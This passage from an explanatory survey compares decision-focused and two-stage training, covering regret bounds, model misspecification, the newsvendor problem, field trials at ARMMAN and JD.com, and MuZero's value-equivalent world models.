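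The constant γ sets the scale, and α describes how rare near-ties are. With α = 0, the condition allows any number of them. With α = 1, which is typical when average times depend linearly on the features, halving t halves the limit on the probability of a gap that small. A very large α means the gap almost never falls below some minimum.

If the family contains the truth, regret then shrinks at the following rates, leaving out logarithms.

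| | Two-stage training | Decision-focused training | Reduction in the bounds from 100 times as much data |
|---|---|---|---|
| General α | n^(−(1+α)/2) | n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) | |
| α = 0 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | 10-fold for both |
| α = 1 | n^(−1) | n^(−2/3) | 100-fold against 22-fold |
| α = 2 | n^(−3/2) | n^(−3/4) | 1,000-fold against 32-fold |

In two-stage training, the estimates are off by about 1/√n, so the planner picks a worse route only when the gap between routes is about that size or smaller. This happens with probability of about (1/√n)^α, and each mistake makes the route worse by about 1/√n. Multiplying the two gives the two-stage rate, n^(−(1+α)/2). The argument works only if the estimates are good in nearly every traffic situation, not just on average, so Hu and colleagues assume this. For decision-focused training, they instead assume that exact ties have probability zero.

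They also prove that no method can beat the decision-focused rate if the only assumption is that the family contains the right rule for choosing routes. Two-stage training beats that rate under a stronger assumption, that the family contains the true average times.

### A one-dimensional example

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem small enough to solve by hand. The planner chooses w = 1 or w = −1, and its loss is w·Y. A feature x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and Y equals x plus normal noise with variance σ². The planner should choose 1 when x is negative and −1 when it is positive. The developer knows that the average Y rises one for one with x but not where it crosses zero, so each candidate model predicts x − θ for some θ, and the true θ is 0.

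A model with the wrong θ makes mistakes only when x lies between 0 and θ. Each mistake produces a regret of 2|x|, because the planner's average loss is |x| when it could have been −|x|. Averaged over all x, the regret is θ²/2.

Least squares sets θ to the average of x minus the average of Y, which is the average noise with its sign reversed. This estimate has mean zero and variance σ²/n, so the average regret of two-stage training is σ²/(2n).

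Decision-focused training picks the θ with the lowest total cost on the training data. Its regret has no simple formula, so Hu and colleagues simulated both methods with σ² = 1, running 500 repetitions at each of several sample sizes from 32 to 2,048. On a log-log plot of regret against sample size n, regret proportional to n^(−k) is a straight line with slope −k. The slopes were −1.02 for two-stage training and −0.669 for decision-focused training, very close to the −1 and −2/3 that the theory gives for α = 1. Doubling the data therefore halves the regret of two-stage training but reduces the regret of decision-focused training by only about 37%.

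Decision-focused training is slower here because the decision loss discards most of the data. For example, a model with θ = 0 and a model with θ = 0.1 make different decisions, and so have different decision losses, only when x is between 0 and 0.1, which is about 5% of the examples. With squared error, every example helps distinguish the two models, because x − Y is an equally good estimate of θ at every value of x.

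The problem gets worse as the threshold approaches its best value, 0. Moving the threshold from 0 to a small θ raises the average cost by θ²/2, but only about nθ/2 examples affect the comparison, and their noise changes the measured average cost by about √(θ/n). Training can reliably rule out θ only when θ² is larger than √(θ/n), which requires θ to be above roughly n^(−1/3). The regret is therefore around n^(−2/3).

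The difference remains even without noise. Least squares then finds θ = 0 from a single example, while decision-focused training still can't distinguish between values of θ that lie between two neighbouring observations of x, and its regret falls like 1/n². Liu points out that discarding information can also help when the family is misspecified, because it keeps training focused on the examples that affect decisions.

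### When the family does not contain the truth

*Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients* (Gupta and Huang, 2024) tests this case with a planner that can take or leave a single item. The item's average cost depends on a feature x, which is spread evenly between 0 and 2. The cost falls from 2 at x = 0 to −0.2 at x = 0.55, then stays at −0.2. The planner should take the item whenever x is above 0.5, where the average cost is negative. With unlimited data, the straight line with the smallest squared error crosses zero near x = 1.14, so the planner wrongly leaves the item when x is between 0.5 and 1.14 and misses about 42% of the possible savings. Any downward-sloping line that crosses zero at x = 0.5 would capture all of the savings.

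In the experiments, which used lopsided noise, SPO+'s regret stayed well above zero as the data grew, as did that of two-stage training, DBB and FY. The previous section's guarantees don't apply here, because the model family doesn't contain the truth and the noise isn't symmetric. When the family does contain the truth, two-stage training usually does at least as well as SPO+. When the true cost was linear, every method Gupta and Huang tried had a relative regret below 0.6% with only 20 examples.

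Their own perturbation-gradient losses do have a guarantee for misspecified models. The previous section gave a version that adds a multiple h of the true times to the estimates. The guarantee is for a version that subtracts it:

(z(ĉ) − z(ĉ − hc)) / h,

where z is again the smallest predicted total. Take the two routes with true times (20, 18) and h = 1. For estimates of (20, 21), the planner picks the 20-minute route, and this loss is 20, while the adding version gives 19. For (20, 19), it picks the 18-minute route, and the losses are 19 and 18. The subtracting version never understates the true time of the chosen route, so it penalises choices that were only just right. The adding version never overstates it, so it is too lenient on choices that were only just wrong.

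Gupta and Huang prove that, with h around 1/√n, the model that minimises this loss has an average regret at most about B√(ν ln(m + 1)/n) above that of the best model in the family. The bound holds even if no model in the family is correct, but the proof assumes that predictions vary smoothly from case to case instead of piling up on a single value. The bound also applies only if training finds the minimum. Unlike SPO+, this loss is not bowl-shaped, and in the worst case minimising it is as hard as problems with no known fast general algorithm. They start from the SPO+ solution and improve it by ordinary gradient descent.

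On the standard grid, the paper's losses did about as well as SPO+ and FY. Many routes there are probably close to the best, so the paper introduces a harder version with one safe route and one risky route. Every other road is worse, and a sixth feature determines which of the two routes is faster. There, the paper's losses had a clear advantage.

Even the best model in a poorly chosen family can perform badly. Hu and colleagues tested three model families on the 5 × 5 grid. Road costs followed a degree-5 polynomial of five features, and the training sets had between 50 and 1,000 examples. The team used SPO+ for decision-focused training because minimising regret directly took too long.

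| Model family | Method with lower regret |
|---|---|
| Linear in 31 polynomial terms (contains the truth) | Two-stage |
| Linear in the five original features (misspecified) | SPO+ |
| Flexible kernel model (can approximate the truth closely) | Two-stage |

SPO+ got the best results from the five-feature model, but regret was sometimes still high. The kernel model with two-stage training did almost as well as the model that could represent the true relationship. A developer whose simple model leads to poor decisions can therefore often improve them more by changing the model than by changing the loss.

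That takes enough data. If the developer assumes only that the average times are smooth, with β derivatives, the two-stage rate becomes n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+p)). With five features (p = 5), β = 2 and α = 1, this is n^(−4/9), which is slower than 1/√n. Sometimes a developer also needs a model simple enough for staff to read, such as a shallow decision tree. Hu and colleagues see this as a good case for decision-focused training.

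### The newsvendor problem

The bounds so far assume a linear objective, meaning that the total cost is a simple sum, as it is for routes, so averages are all the planner needs. The standard example where this fails is the newsvendor problem. A shop orders w units before it knows the demand D, and pays u for each unsold unit and s for each unit it is short:

cost(w, D) = u·max(w − D, 0) + s·max(D − w, 0).

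Suppose demand is 80, 100 or 150 with equal probability, each unsold unit costs u = 1, and each unit short costs s = 4. Mean demand is 110. If the shop orders 110 units, its cost is 30, 10 or 160, which averages about 67. If it orders 150, its cost is 70, 50 or 0, which averages 40. A shop that orders a perfectly forecast mean therefore has an average cost two-thirds higher than necessary.

To find the best order, let F(w) be the probability that demand is at most w. Ordering one more unit than w costs the shop u with probability F(w) and saves it s with probability 1 − F(w). The expected cost and saving are equal when F(w) = s/(s + u), which is 0.8 here, so the shop should order the 80th percentile of demand.

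Two-stage training can still work in this problem, as long as the developer trains the component to predict the right percentile of demand, or the whole distribution, instead of the mean. Liu cites counterexamples with several products in which no single list of predicted numbers leads to the best order, so the component has to predict a distribution.

### How wrong the model has to be

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to solve problems of this kind. The first two use a family of probability distributions, such as normal distributions with an unknown mean. Estimate-then-optimise, a form of two-stage training, picks the distribution under which the recorded data are most probable, then finds the best order for it. Integrated training, which is decision-focused, picks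 the distribution whose best order would have been cheapest on the recorded data. Sample average approximation uses no model and picks the order that would have been cheapest on those data.

If the model family contains the true distribution, the regret of all three methods shrinks like 1/n, so the gap between them is smaller than in Hu and colleagues' linear problems. Two-stage training still does best. With enough data, it is no more likely than integrated training to exceed any given level of regret, and integrated training is no more likely to do so than sample averaging. This follows from the Cramér–Rao bound, which implies that in large samples no other standard estimator varies less than the maximum-likelihood estimate used in two-stage training.

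If the family does not contain the true distribution, the order reverses. With unlimited data, the regret of sample averaging goes to zero. The regret of the other two methods can converge to a positive value, which is never higher for integrated training than for two-stage training.

Taken literally, this means that even a tiny flaw in the model reverses the ranking. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, work out what happens with limited data. They split the regret into a constant and two terms that shrink like 1/√n and 1/n. Integrated training is never worse on the constant or the 1/√n term. Its 1/√n term is zero because it converges to the lowest point of the average cost curve, where the curve is flat and small errors hardly matter. With a misspecified model, two-stage training generally converges to a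 point on a slope, where small errors change the cost in proportion. The 1/n term favours two-stage training when the model is right or nearly right. If the other two terms are small enough, two-stage training is then less likely to produce very large regrets.

*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, by Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), compares the size of the model's flaw with the noise in the data, which is about 1/√n for n data points. If the flaw is much smaller than the noise, two-stage training does best and sample averaging worst. If the flaw is much larger, the order reverses. When the two are similar, two-stage training has the largest systematic error but varies least from one dataset to another, sample averaging has the smallest systematic error but varies most, and integrated training falls between them on both. In simulated newsvendor problems where the flaw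 and the noise were similar, integrated training had the lowest regret.

This suggests the right choice can change as data accumulate. The noise is around 0.1 with 100 examples and 0.001 with a million, while the flaw in a fixed model stays the same size. A developer who keeps the same simple model for years may therefore do best with two-stage training at first and integrated training later.

How much a flaw in the model harms the decision also depends on the kind of flaw. Lan and colleagues describe a family of normal distributions with an unknown mean and a true distribution that is slightly skewed. A skewed distribution is never normal, but a small skew acts almost exactly like a shift in the mean, which the family can represent, so to a first approximation it does no harm to the decision.

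### Other assumptions behind the bounds

All of these results assume n independent examples from the same distribution as future cases. A thousand traffic records from one rainy week contain much less information than a thousand from separate days across the year. The bounds for route planning also assume that the developer sees the travel time on every road, not just the roads somebody drove.

The constraints must be known as well. Suppose a van has room for 10 parcels on half of all days and 20 on the rest. The average is 15, but a load of 15 won't fit on half of all days. Liu explains that a planner facing such uncertainty generally needs the whole distribution of the available space, and has to decide how often it can accept a plan that fails.

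Finally, the proofs hold the distribution of travel times fixed, whichever route the planner recommends, so they don't cover performative predictions.

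## Field trials: choosing whom to call in a health programme, and how much stock to order

Most evidence for decision-focused training comes from proofs and simulations, but two organisations have tested it on real decisions. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, used it to choose which mothers its health workers should call. JD.com, China's largest retailer by revenue, used a related method to decide how much stock to order.

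ARMMAN's mMitra programme sends women weekly automated voice messages with health advice from pregnancy until the child's first birthday. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line, and about 22% drop out within three months. A phone call from a health worker can persuade a mother to keep listening, but the staff can make only a few hundred calls a week.

### Ranking mothers by what a call would change

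ARMMAN counts a mother as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The component is a small neural network that uses details from her registration, such as age, income, education and language, to predict her chance of being engaged next week. It predicts four probabilities, one for each combination of whether she is engaged now and whether she gets a call.

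The decision stage treats the programme as a *restless bandit*, a model for sharing a limited number of actions among many independent processes that keep changing even when no one acts on them. Computing the best schedule exactly is impractical for thousands of mothers, so the planner gives each mother a score, the *Whittle index*. Suppose the planner earns one point for every week a mother is engaged, plus a subsidy for every week it doesn't call her. Her index is the smallest subsidy that makes not calling her as good as calling her. Each week the health workers call the K mothers with the highest indices, where K is the number of calls they have time for.

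Suppose mothers A and B have both stopped listening, and each has a 10% chance of listening next week without a call. A call raises the chance to 50% for A and 70% for B. Once listening, A has a 90% chance of still listening a week later, while B has a 30% chance. If calls affect only mothers who have stopped, and later weeks count as much as early ones, then getting A to listen next week adds 1/(1 − (0.9 − 0.1)) = 5 engaged weeks on average. For B the figure is 1/(1 − (0.3 − 0.1)) = 1.25. A call is therefore worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 weeks for A and 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75 weeks for B, so the planner calls A first, even though a call is more likely to work on B. A list of the mothers least likely to listen next week would rank the two equally, because each has the same 10% chance without a call.

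### Training through the ranking

In two-stage training, the network learns to make the recorded sequences of engaged and unengaged weeks as probable as possible. In decision-focused training, the slope of the programme's results is again a product, this time of four factors:

d(results)/d(calls) · d(calls)/d(indices) · d(indices)/d(probabilities) · d(probabilities)/d(weights).

The second factor causes the same problem as in route planning, because a small change in the indices usually leaves the top K mothers unchanged. In *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2023) made the ranking differentiable, so that the choice of calls changes smoothly with the indices. They also made the method fast enough for programmes of realistic size.

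The first factor is hard to estimate because the records show only what happened under the old call schedule. Training therefore reweights the records. If the old schedule gave a mother a 10% chance of a call and the new one would give her 30%, the outcome of her call counts three times. These weights multiply over several weeks, so a few mothers can dominate the estimate. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) warns that such estimates are often unstable with limited data and need extensive tuning. Data on calls are especially scarce, since more than 80% of the mothers in its studies never received one.

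### Three trials of the two-stage system

ARMMAN and its research partners, mostly from Google and Harvard, first tested a two-stage system in April 2021, in a seven-week trial with 23,003 mothers. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, report that it reduced the loss of engagement by 32% compared with making no calls. The p-value was 0.044, so a difference at least this large would arise about 4% of the time if the calls had no effect. Calling mothers in order of registration reduced the loss by only 5%, which was not statistically significant.

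Two follow-up trials in January and May 2022, with 44,000 and 15,000 mothers, found no significant benefit. The network in the May trial had the smallest average prediction error of the three trials, yet its calls prevented less disengagement than those in April 2021. The trials involved different mothers and different numbers of calls, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of accuracy.

### Comparing the two kinds of training

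Verma, Mate and colleagues describe the first field trial of decision-focused training in *Case Study*, a workshop paper that preceded *Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health* (2023). They divided 9,000 mothers into three groups of 3,000. Health workers called no one in the first group, mothers chosen by a two-stage model in the second, and mothers chosen by a decision-focused model with the same network design in the third. The workers made 300 calls a week in each of the last two groups for six weeks, and the researchers tracked all three groups for four more weeks.

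The main outcome was how far engagement fell below its starting level, added up over the weeks. The group without calls lost 1,765 engaged weeks. The two-stage group lost 181 fewer (10%, p = 0.48), and the decision-focused group lost 560 fewer (31%, p = 0.024). That is about one extra engaged week for every three calls with decision-focused training, and about one for every ten with two-stage training.

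The p-value of 0.024 implies a wide 95% confidence interval around the 31% reduction, very roughly 4% to 60%. In the workshop paper, Verma, Mate and colleagues tested each model against no calls, but did not test the two models against each other on this outcome. If that comparison were about as noisy as the other two, its p-value would be around 0.13. The trial is therefore good evidence that the decision-focused model's calls helped, but weaker evidence that they helped more than the two-stage model's.

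The original significance tests also treated mothers as independent, although whether one mother gets a call depends on how the others rank. Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, developed a method that accounts for this. It compares the mothers selected for calls with those in the no-call group whom the same model would have selected. Their re-analysis confirmed the trial's conclusions.

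The two models did differ significantly on some secondary measures. Mothers in the decision-focused group listened to each message for 17 seconds longer on average in the two weeks after a call than in the two weeks before, compared with 7 seconds longer in the two-stage group. But the models selected different mothers, and some may have been listening less for a time and would have recovered without a call, so these figures don't measure the effect of the calls alone.

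Verma, Mate and colleagues then estimated each mother's true probabilities from her behaviour during the trial and worked out whom an ideal planner would have called.

| | Two-stage | Decision-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the probabilities, all mothers | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Average error, mothers on the ideal call list | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Share of the model's call list that was also on the ideal list | 22% | 41% |

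The decision-focused model was less accurate overall but slightly more accurate for the mothers who most needed calls, as one would expect if a misspecified model can't be right about everyone. Its indices formed two clusters, one high and one low, while the two-stage model's formed only one, so the decision-focused model separated the mothers to call from the rest more clearly. The "true" probabilities in this analysis are rough because they are based on a few weeks of data and few calls.

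### From listening to health

ARMMAN adopted the decision-focused model, and a 2024 trial reported in *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether its calls also changed mothers' health behaviour. The trial enrolled 34,453 mothers in three cohorts and compared the model's calls with no calls. It had no two-stage group, so it adds no evidence on which kind of training works better. Listening time rose by 3.6% among mothers who received calls and fell by 8.5% among comparable mothers who did not.

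Interviewers who didn't know which group a mother belonged to then asked 23 questions about health and the programme. In the first two cohorts, 31% of mothers who received calls took calcium after delivery, compared with 24% of those who didn't (p = 0.041). For iron, the shares were 28% and 23% (p = 0.098). Mothers who received calls scored higher on a question about their baby's birth weight (p = 0.008), but most other answers barely differed. With 23 questions, about one should fall below p = 0.05 by chance, and none of these results would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of questions. The third cohort showed no significant difference, which Dasgupta and colleagues attribute to its already high level of listening.

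The comparison may also make the calls look more effective than they were. Of the mothers selected for a health worker's call, the survey included only those who had answered it, whereas the no-call group included mothers who might not have answered one. Everyone in the analysis answered the survey call, which reduces this difference but may not remove it.

### Ordering stock without a separate forecast

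JD.com's model replaces both the forecast and the planner. In *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning*, Qi, Shi and colleagues trained a neural network to output the order quantity directly from past sales, suppliers' delivery times, current stock and other product data. The inventory problem here is harder than the newsvendor problem because leftover stock carries over to later days and delivery times are uncertain.

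The researchers created training targets by working out what each past order should have been, given the demand and delivery times that followed. Suppose an order arrives ten days before the next one and, as in the field experiment, holding a unit costs 12 a day and being a unit short costs 88 a day. A unit stocked for the tenth day would be held for nine days, costing 9 × 12 = 108, while making that customer wait a day for the next order costs 88. The best order therefore covers nine days of demand, minus whatever is still in stock when it arrives.

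These targets include no safety margin because they are set in hindsight, when no uncertainty remains. A network trained to match them on squared error would learn their average and tend to order too little, like the shop that orders mean demand. Liu notes that guarantees for models that output decisions directly depend heavily on how well the training loss matches the decision loss.

In a test on recorded data for 24,333 food products, the network's total cost was about 10% lower than that of two-stage methods built from the same kinds of neural network. The field experiment ran for 30 days from 30 March 2020 and compared the new model with JD.com's existing system, which forecast demand and delivery times before choosing an order. The new model handled 6,097 combinations of product and warehouse, mainly tea sets and cooking ingredients. Its holding costs were 26% lower than in the comparison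 group, its shortage costs 52% lower, and its total cost 40% lower. Its products were out of stock on 17% of days, against 26% in the comparison group.

JD.com's marketing and retail teams volunteered the products for Qi and colleagues' experiment, so assignment was not random. The researchers then picked comparison products with similar demand and delivery times. In the month before the experiment, the volunteered products cost about 6% less to manage than the comparison products. After adjusting for that gap and for rising costs in the comparison group, the reduction is about 37%. Other differences between the teams could still explain part of it, and the old system differed from the new one in more than its training target. The 10% from the recorded data is a cleaner estimate of what direct training adds, although it comes from different products.

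Hu, Qi and colleagues (2024) report in *Supercharged by Advanced Analytics, JD.com Attains Agility, Resilience, and Shared Value* that JD.com's managers could accept the model's suggestion, change it or ignore it. In a pilot that began in May 2020, the share of order value they accepted unchanged rose from 14% to about 71% in two months.

A suggested order is harder to judge when it isn't calculated from a forecast. In a two-stage system, a manager who knows about an upcoming promotion can raise the demand forecast and let the planner recalculate the order. If storage becomes more expensive, the company can change the cost in the planner and keep the forecasting model. JD.com's network learned from targets that already included the costs, so when costs change, the company has to compute new targets and retrain the network. To make orders somewhat easier to judge, Qi and colleagues have the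 network also output forecasts of demand and delivery time. Staff can sometimes spot a bad order from an odd forecast, but no explicit formula connects the two, so a sensible forecast does not guarantee a sensible order. ARMMAN's system keeps its planner, so staff can change the number of weekly calls without retraining the network.

### How long the gains last, and who receives them

Both experiments were short. The ARMMAN comparison covered ten weeks of a programme that lasts more than a year for each mother, and JD.com's covered 30 days during China's recovery from its first pandemic lockdowns. The two-stage system's results at ARMMAN ranged from a 32% reduction to no significant effect within about a year, so the decision-focused model's 31% reduction could also change a lot in a repeat trial.

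Retraining could narrow what the model learns. The networks in the two follow-up trials of 2022 learned from data from the preceding trials, where an earlier model had chosen many of the calls. Such data contain little about how mothers with low rankings respond to a call, just as the bank's data don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Making some calls at random would help supply the missing data.

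Mothers also rank higher on the index if a call is likely to change their behaviour, and these aren't necessarily the mothers in greatest need. A mother who shares a phone or has poor reception may gain little from a call and rank low every week. In the 2024 trial, ARMMAN considered only mothers who had answered a message in the previous four weeks, to avoid wasting calls on dead numbers. This cut the pool from 34,453 to 19,970 and probably excluded many mothers who had lost touch with the programme. ARMMAN also limited each mother to one call, which spread the calls more widely. The engagement results are averages over whole groups, so they don't show whether poorer or less educated mothers received fewer calls or benefited less. ARMMAN records income, education and language at registration, so researchers could compare calls and benefits across these groups.

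## A world model that feeds a game-playing search: MuZero

A *world model* predicts what happens next in a whole environment, given the current situation and a possible action, much as ARMMAN's network predicts how one mother will respond to a call. A program can use it to try out long sequences of actions without taking them. The world model is the component, and the search that compares the sequences is the decision stage. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without being given their rules. It trains its world model to predict the quantities its search uses rather than the next screen.

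### Better predictions, worse control

Developers usually train a world model by maximum likelihood, which means making the recorded next situations as probable as possible under the model. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested whether higher likelihood leads to better control. They trained 1,000 models of a pole balancing on a cart and 2,400 models of a running "half-cheetah", then had a planner choose actions using each one. The planner tended to earn more reward with models that had higher likelihood on data from expert runs, but they found no clear relationship between reward and likelihood on data covering the full range of situations, a problem they called *objective mismatch*.

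They also built a model that predicts well but is poor for control. They started with a pole-balancing model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. Because they searched for this model on purpose, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one like it.

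To remedy this, they gave more weight to examples near the best path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best path in advance. Models trained only on points very close to that path did worse, because they had learned nothing about what happens when the cart strays from it.

Accuracy does guarantee something. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, quote a bound on the error a model makes when it estimates the total reward of a policy:

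error ≤ √2·γR/(1 − γ)² · (√ε_M + 2√ε_π).

R is the largest possible reward per step, and the discount γ, which is below 1, is the weight of a reward one step later. ε_M is an upper limit on the model's prediction error on the situations in its training data, and ε_π is an upper limit on how far the policy departs from the one that gathered those data. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so the bound is very loose. The second term also does not shrink as the model becomes more accurate on its training data.

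### How MuZero plans and learns

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, build MuZero from three neural networks:

- The representation function, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t), turns the observations so far, such as recent board positions, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
- The dynamics function, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), takes a hidden state and a possible action and outputs the predicted reward and the next hidden state.
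- The prediction function, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ), outputs a probability for each next action, called the policy prior, and the value, which is the total reward to expect from there on.

To choose a move, MuZero runs a tree search made up of many short simulations. Each one starts from the current hidden state and repeatedly takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + c·p(a|s)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that took the action, N(s, a) is the number of those simulations, N(s) is the total for all actions, and c changes only slowly. An untried action with a prior of 0.5 gets ten times the bonus of one with a prior of 0.05. When a simulation reaches an untried action, the dynamics function adds a new hidden state to the tree, the prediction function estimates its value, and the search updates the averages along the path. After 800 simulations in board games,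 or 50 in Atari, MuZero picks each move with a probability that depends on how often the simulations tried it.

For training, MuZero takes a position from a finished game, computes its hidden state, and applies the dynamics function to the next K = 5 moves that were really played. The loss is

Σₖ [ℓʳ(u_{t+k}, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(z_{t+k}, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(π_{t+k}, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖², for k = 0 to K.

The first term compares the predicted reward with the observed reward u. The second compares the predicted value with z, which is the final result in a board game. In Atari, z is the sum of the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of the rest. The third compares the policy prior with π, the share of simulations that the search gave to each action. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. No term compares anything with the next observation, so the hidden state can leave out the background of a video game,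 or anything else that doesn't help predict rewards, values and moves.

Each term in this loss compares a prediction with a target, as a local loss does, rather than measuring regret. Training never passes a slope back through the search, so MuZero avoids the flat loss that is a problem for route planners. The search still determines what the model has to predict and supplies some of the targets. Wei and colleagues' survey of 46 papers includes differentiable planning, a family of methods that pass the reward back through the planner and so are closer to decision-focused training in the strict sense. In 2020, Lambert and colleagues reported that such methods had been hard to scale to complex systems.

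MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given the rules, in chess and shogi, and slightly exceeded it in Go. Over 57 Atari games its median score was 2,041% of the human level, against 1,921% for the previous best program, which had no world model. These comparisons change both the search and the loss, so they can't isolate the effect of the loss. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) came closer to isolating it by adding a loss term that made MuZero reconstruct its observations. The model became slightly more accurate, but the overall pattern of results stayed the same. This means MuZero mostly didn't need to predict observations in those tasks, and its strength didn't come from leaving that prediction out.

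### Different screens, same values

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define what a model must get right for planning. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to every situation, planners use the update

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ·v(S′)],

where A is the action π takes in situation s, r is the reward and S′ is the next situation. Repeating the update gives the value of the policy. A model is *value equivalent* to the real environment, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if it gives the same result as the real environment for every policy and function in those sets.

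Suppose an action in a video game leads to screen A or screen B with equal probability, and a model always predicts screen C. If A is worth 10 points, B is worth 2 and C is worth 6, the action's average value is 6, the same as C's. A search that needs only the average value therefore gets the correct number, even though the model never predicts the right screen.

If the game's designers add a bonus that makes A worth 14, the real average rises to 8, but the model still gives 6. Only the true probabilities, 50% for A, 50% for B and nothing for C, give the right average both before and after the change. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that as the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models remain equivalent, until only the true one is left. A value-equivalent model can therefore fail when the task changes, as the road estimates did after the new link opened.

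They also prove that maximum likelihood can miss an equivalent model even when the model family contains one. Suppose the values are the original ones again, and a developer has to choose between two models.

| | Screen A | Screen B | Screen C | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real game | 50% | 50% | 0% | 6.0 |
| Model 1 | 1% | 1% | 98% | 6.0 |
| Model 2 | 90% | 5% | 5% | 9.4 |

Model 1 assigns a probability of only 1% to each screen that really appears, so maximum likelihood selects model 2, which overestimates the value by more than half.

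*Value-aware* model learning turns the definition into a loss:

(E_model[V(x̂)] − E_real[V(x′)])²,

where x̂ is the model's next state, x′ is the real one and V is the current value function. The loss is zero exactly when the two averages agree. MuZero's value term is similar, but instead of V(x′) it uses the rewards that followed x′ plus an estimate of what came after them.

### Unfamiliar actions

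*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) showed that a simplified version of MuZero's loss limits how far the model can be from value equivalence. But a real network's loss never reaches zero. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how close trained models come to value equivalence. The researchers trained 30 agents on pole balancing, 30 on the game Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout, all in versions without randomness. They compared the total reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the game actually gave.

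The model's errors were close to zero over a few steps of the actions MuZero would take, and grew with the length of the sequence. When the researchers tested every possible sequence of eight actions in pole balancing and of four in the other games, the errors tended to be larger for sequences MuZero was less likely to take. In pole balancing and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also very inaccurate at evaluating the policies that the same agents adopted later. This limits the search, which can't find a better policy unless the model predicts that it is better.

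To see how much the search could achieve with the model alone, He and colleagues replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model. They ran the search both with the policy prior and with equal priors for all actions.

| Game | With equal priors | With the policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | Worked to some degree, far worse than with the true rules | Better than the policy network alone, worse than with the true rules |
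| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the policy network alone, worse than with the true rules |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the policy network alone |

The prior saves time in any search. In pole balancing, He and colleagues found that value errors along the simulated paths were also smaller when the prior guided the search. The prior comes from MuZero's past choices, so it keeps the search near the actions that the training data cover.

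Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries all actions in turn and ignores the prior. Performance collapsed even when they gave this search a perfect simulator in place of the world model, so the value network must also have misjudged unfamiliar positions. Their other tests suggest that MuZero plays well anyway because most of the benefit of search comes during training, when it gathers data and sets training targets. Across eight tasks, a version that looked only one step ahead reached a median of 46.7% of full MuZero's performance, while a version that searched fully during training and then played straight from its policy network reached 90.3%.

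Go is an important exception to the weakness of MuZero's learned model. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training, and it still matched a search that used the true rules. In Atari, by contrast, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations.

MuZero gets results only for the actions it takes, just as the bank has repayment data only for the loans it grants. If the model overrates a move, MuZero is likely to play it, and the bad result then enters the training data. Underrating a move can last much longer as a mistake, because MuZero may rarely play that move.

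### When the model itself is random

MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so the same hidden state and action always give the same next state. Some other systems use random models, which sample one of several possible next states. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues prove that the usual value-aware losses are *uncalibrated* for random models (*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, 2025). Here, "uncalibrated" means that a model minimizing the surrogate loss may not minimize the loss it replaces. This sense of the word is unrelated to whether probabilities match frequencies.

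Suppose a move leads to a winning position worth 10 points with probability 0.6 and to a losing position worth 0 otherwise, so its average value is 6. A random model samples the winning position with probability q. In training, the developer draws one sample from the model, compares its value with that of one real outcome, and squares the difference. The result is 100 if the two disagree and 0 if they agree, so the expected loss is

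100·[0.4q + 0.6(1 − q)] = 60 − 20q.

The loss is lowest at q = 1, where the model predicts a certain win and overstates the value by 4 points. The cause becomes visible when the expected loss is split into three parts:

(difference between the averages)² + variance of the model's values + variance of the real values.

The value-aware loss was supposed to contain only the first part. The third part doesn't depend on the model, but the second penalises the model for being random, even when the game is random too. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing at least two samples from the model, using them to estimate the second part, and subtracting that estimate from the loss.

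| q | Model's average value | Usual loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.6 (true) | 6 | 48 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 44 | 28 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

A deterministic model has no variance, so the usual loss works for it even in a random game. The model only needs a hidden state worth 6 points, which may not match any real position. Voelcker and colleagues prove that such a model exists under certain continuity conditions, although training may not find it.

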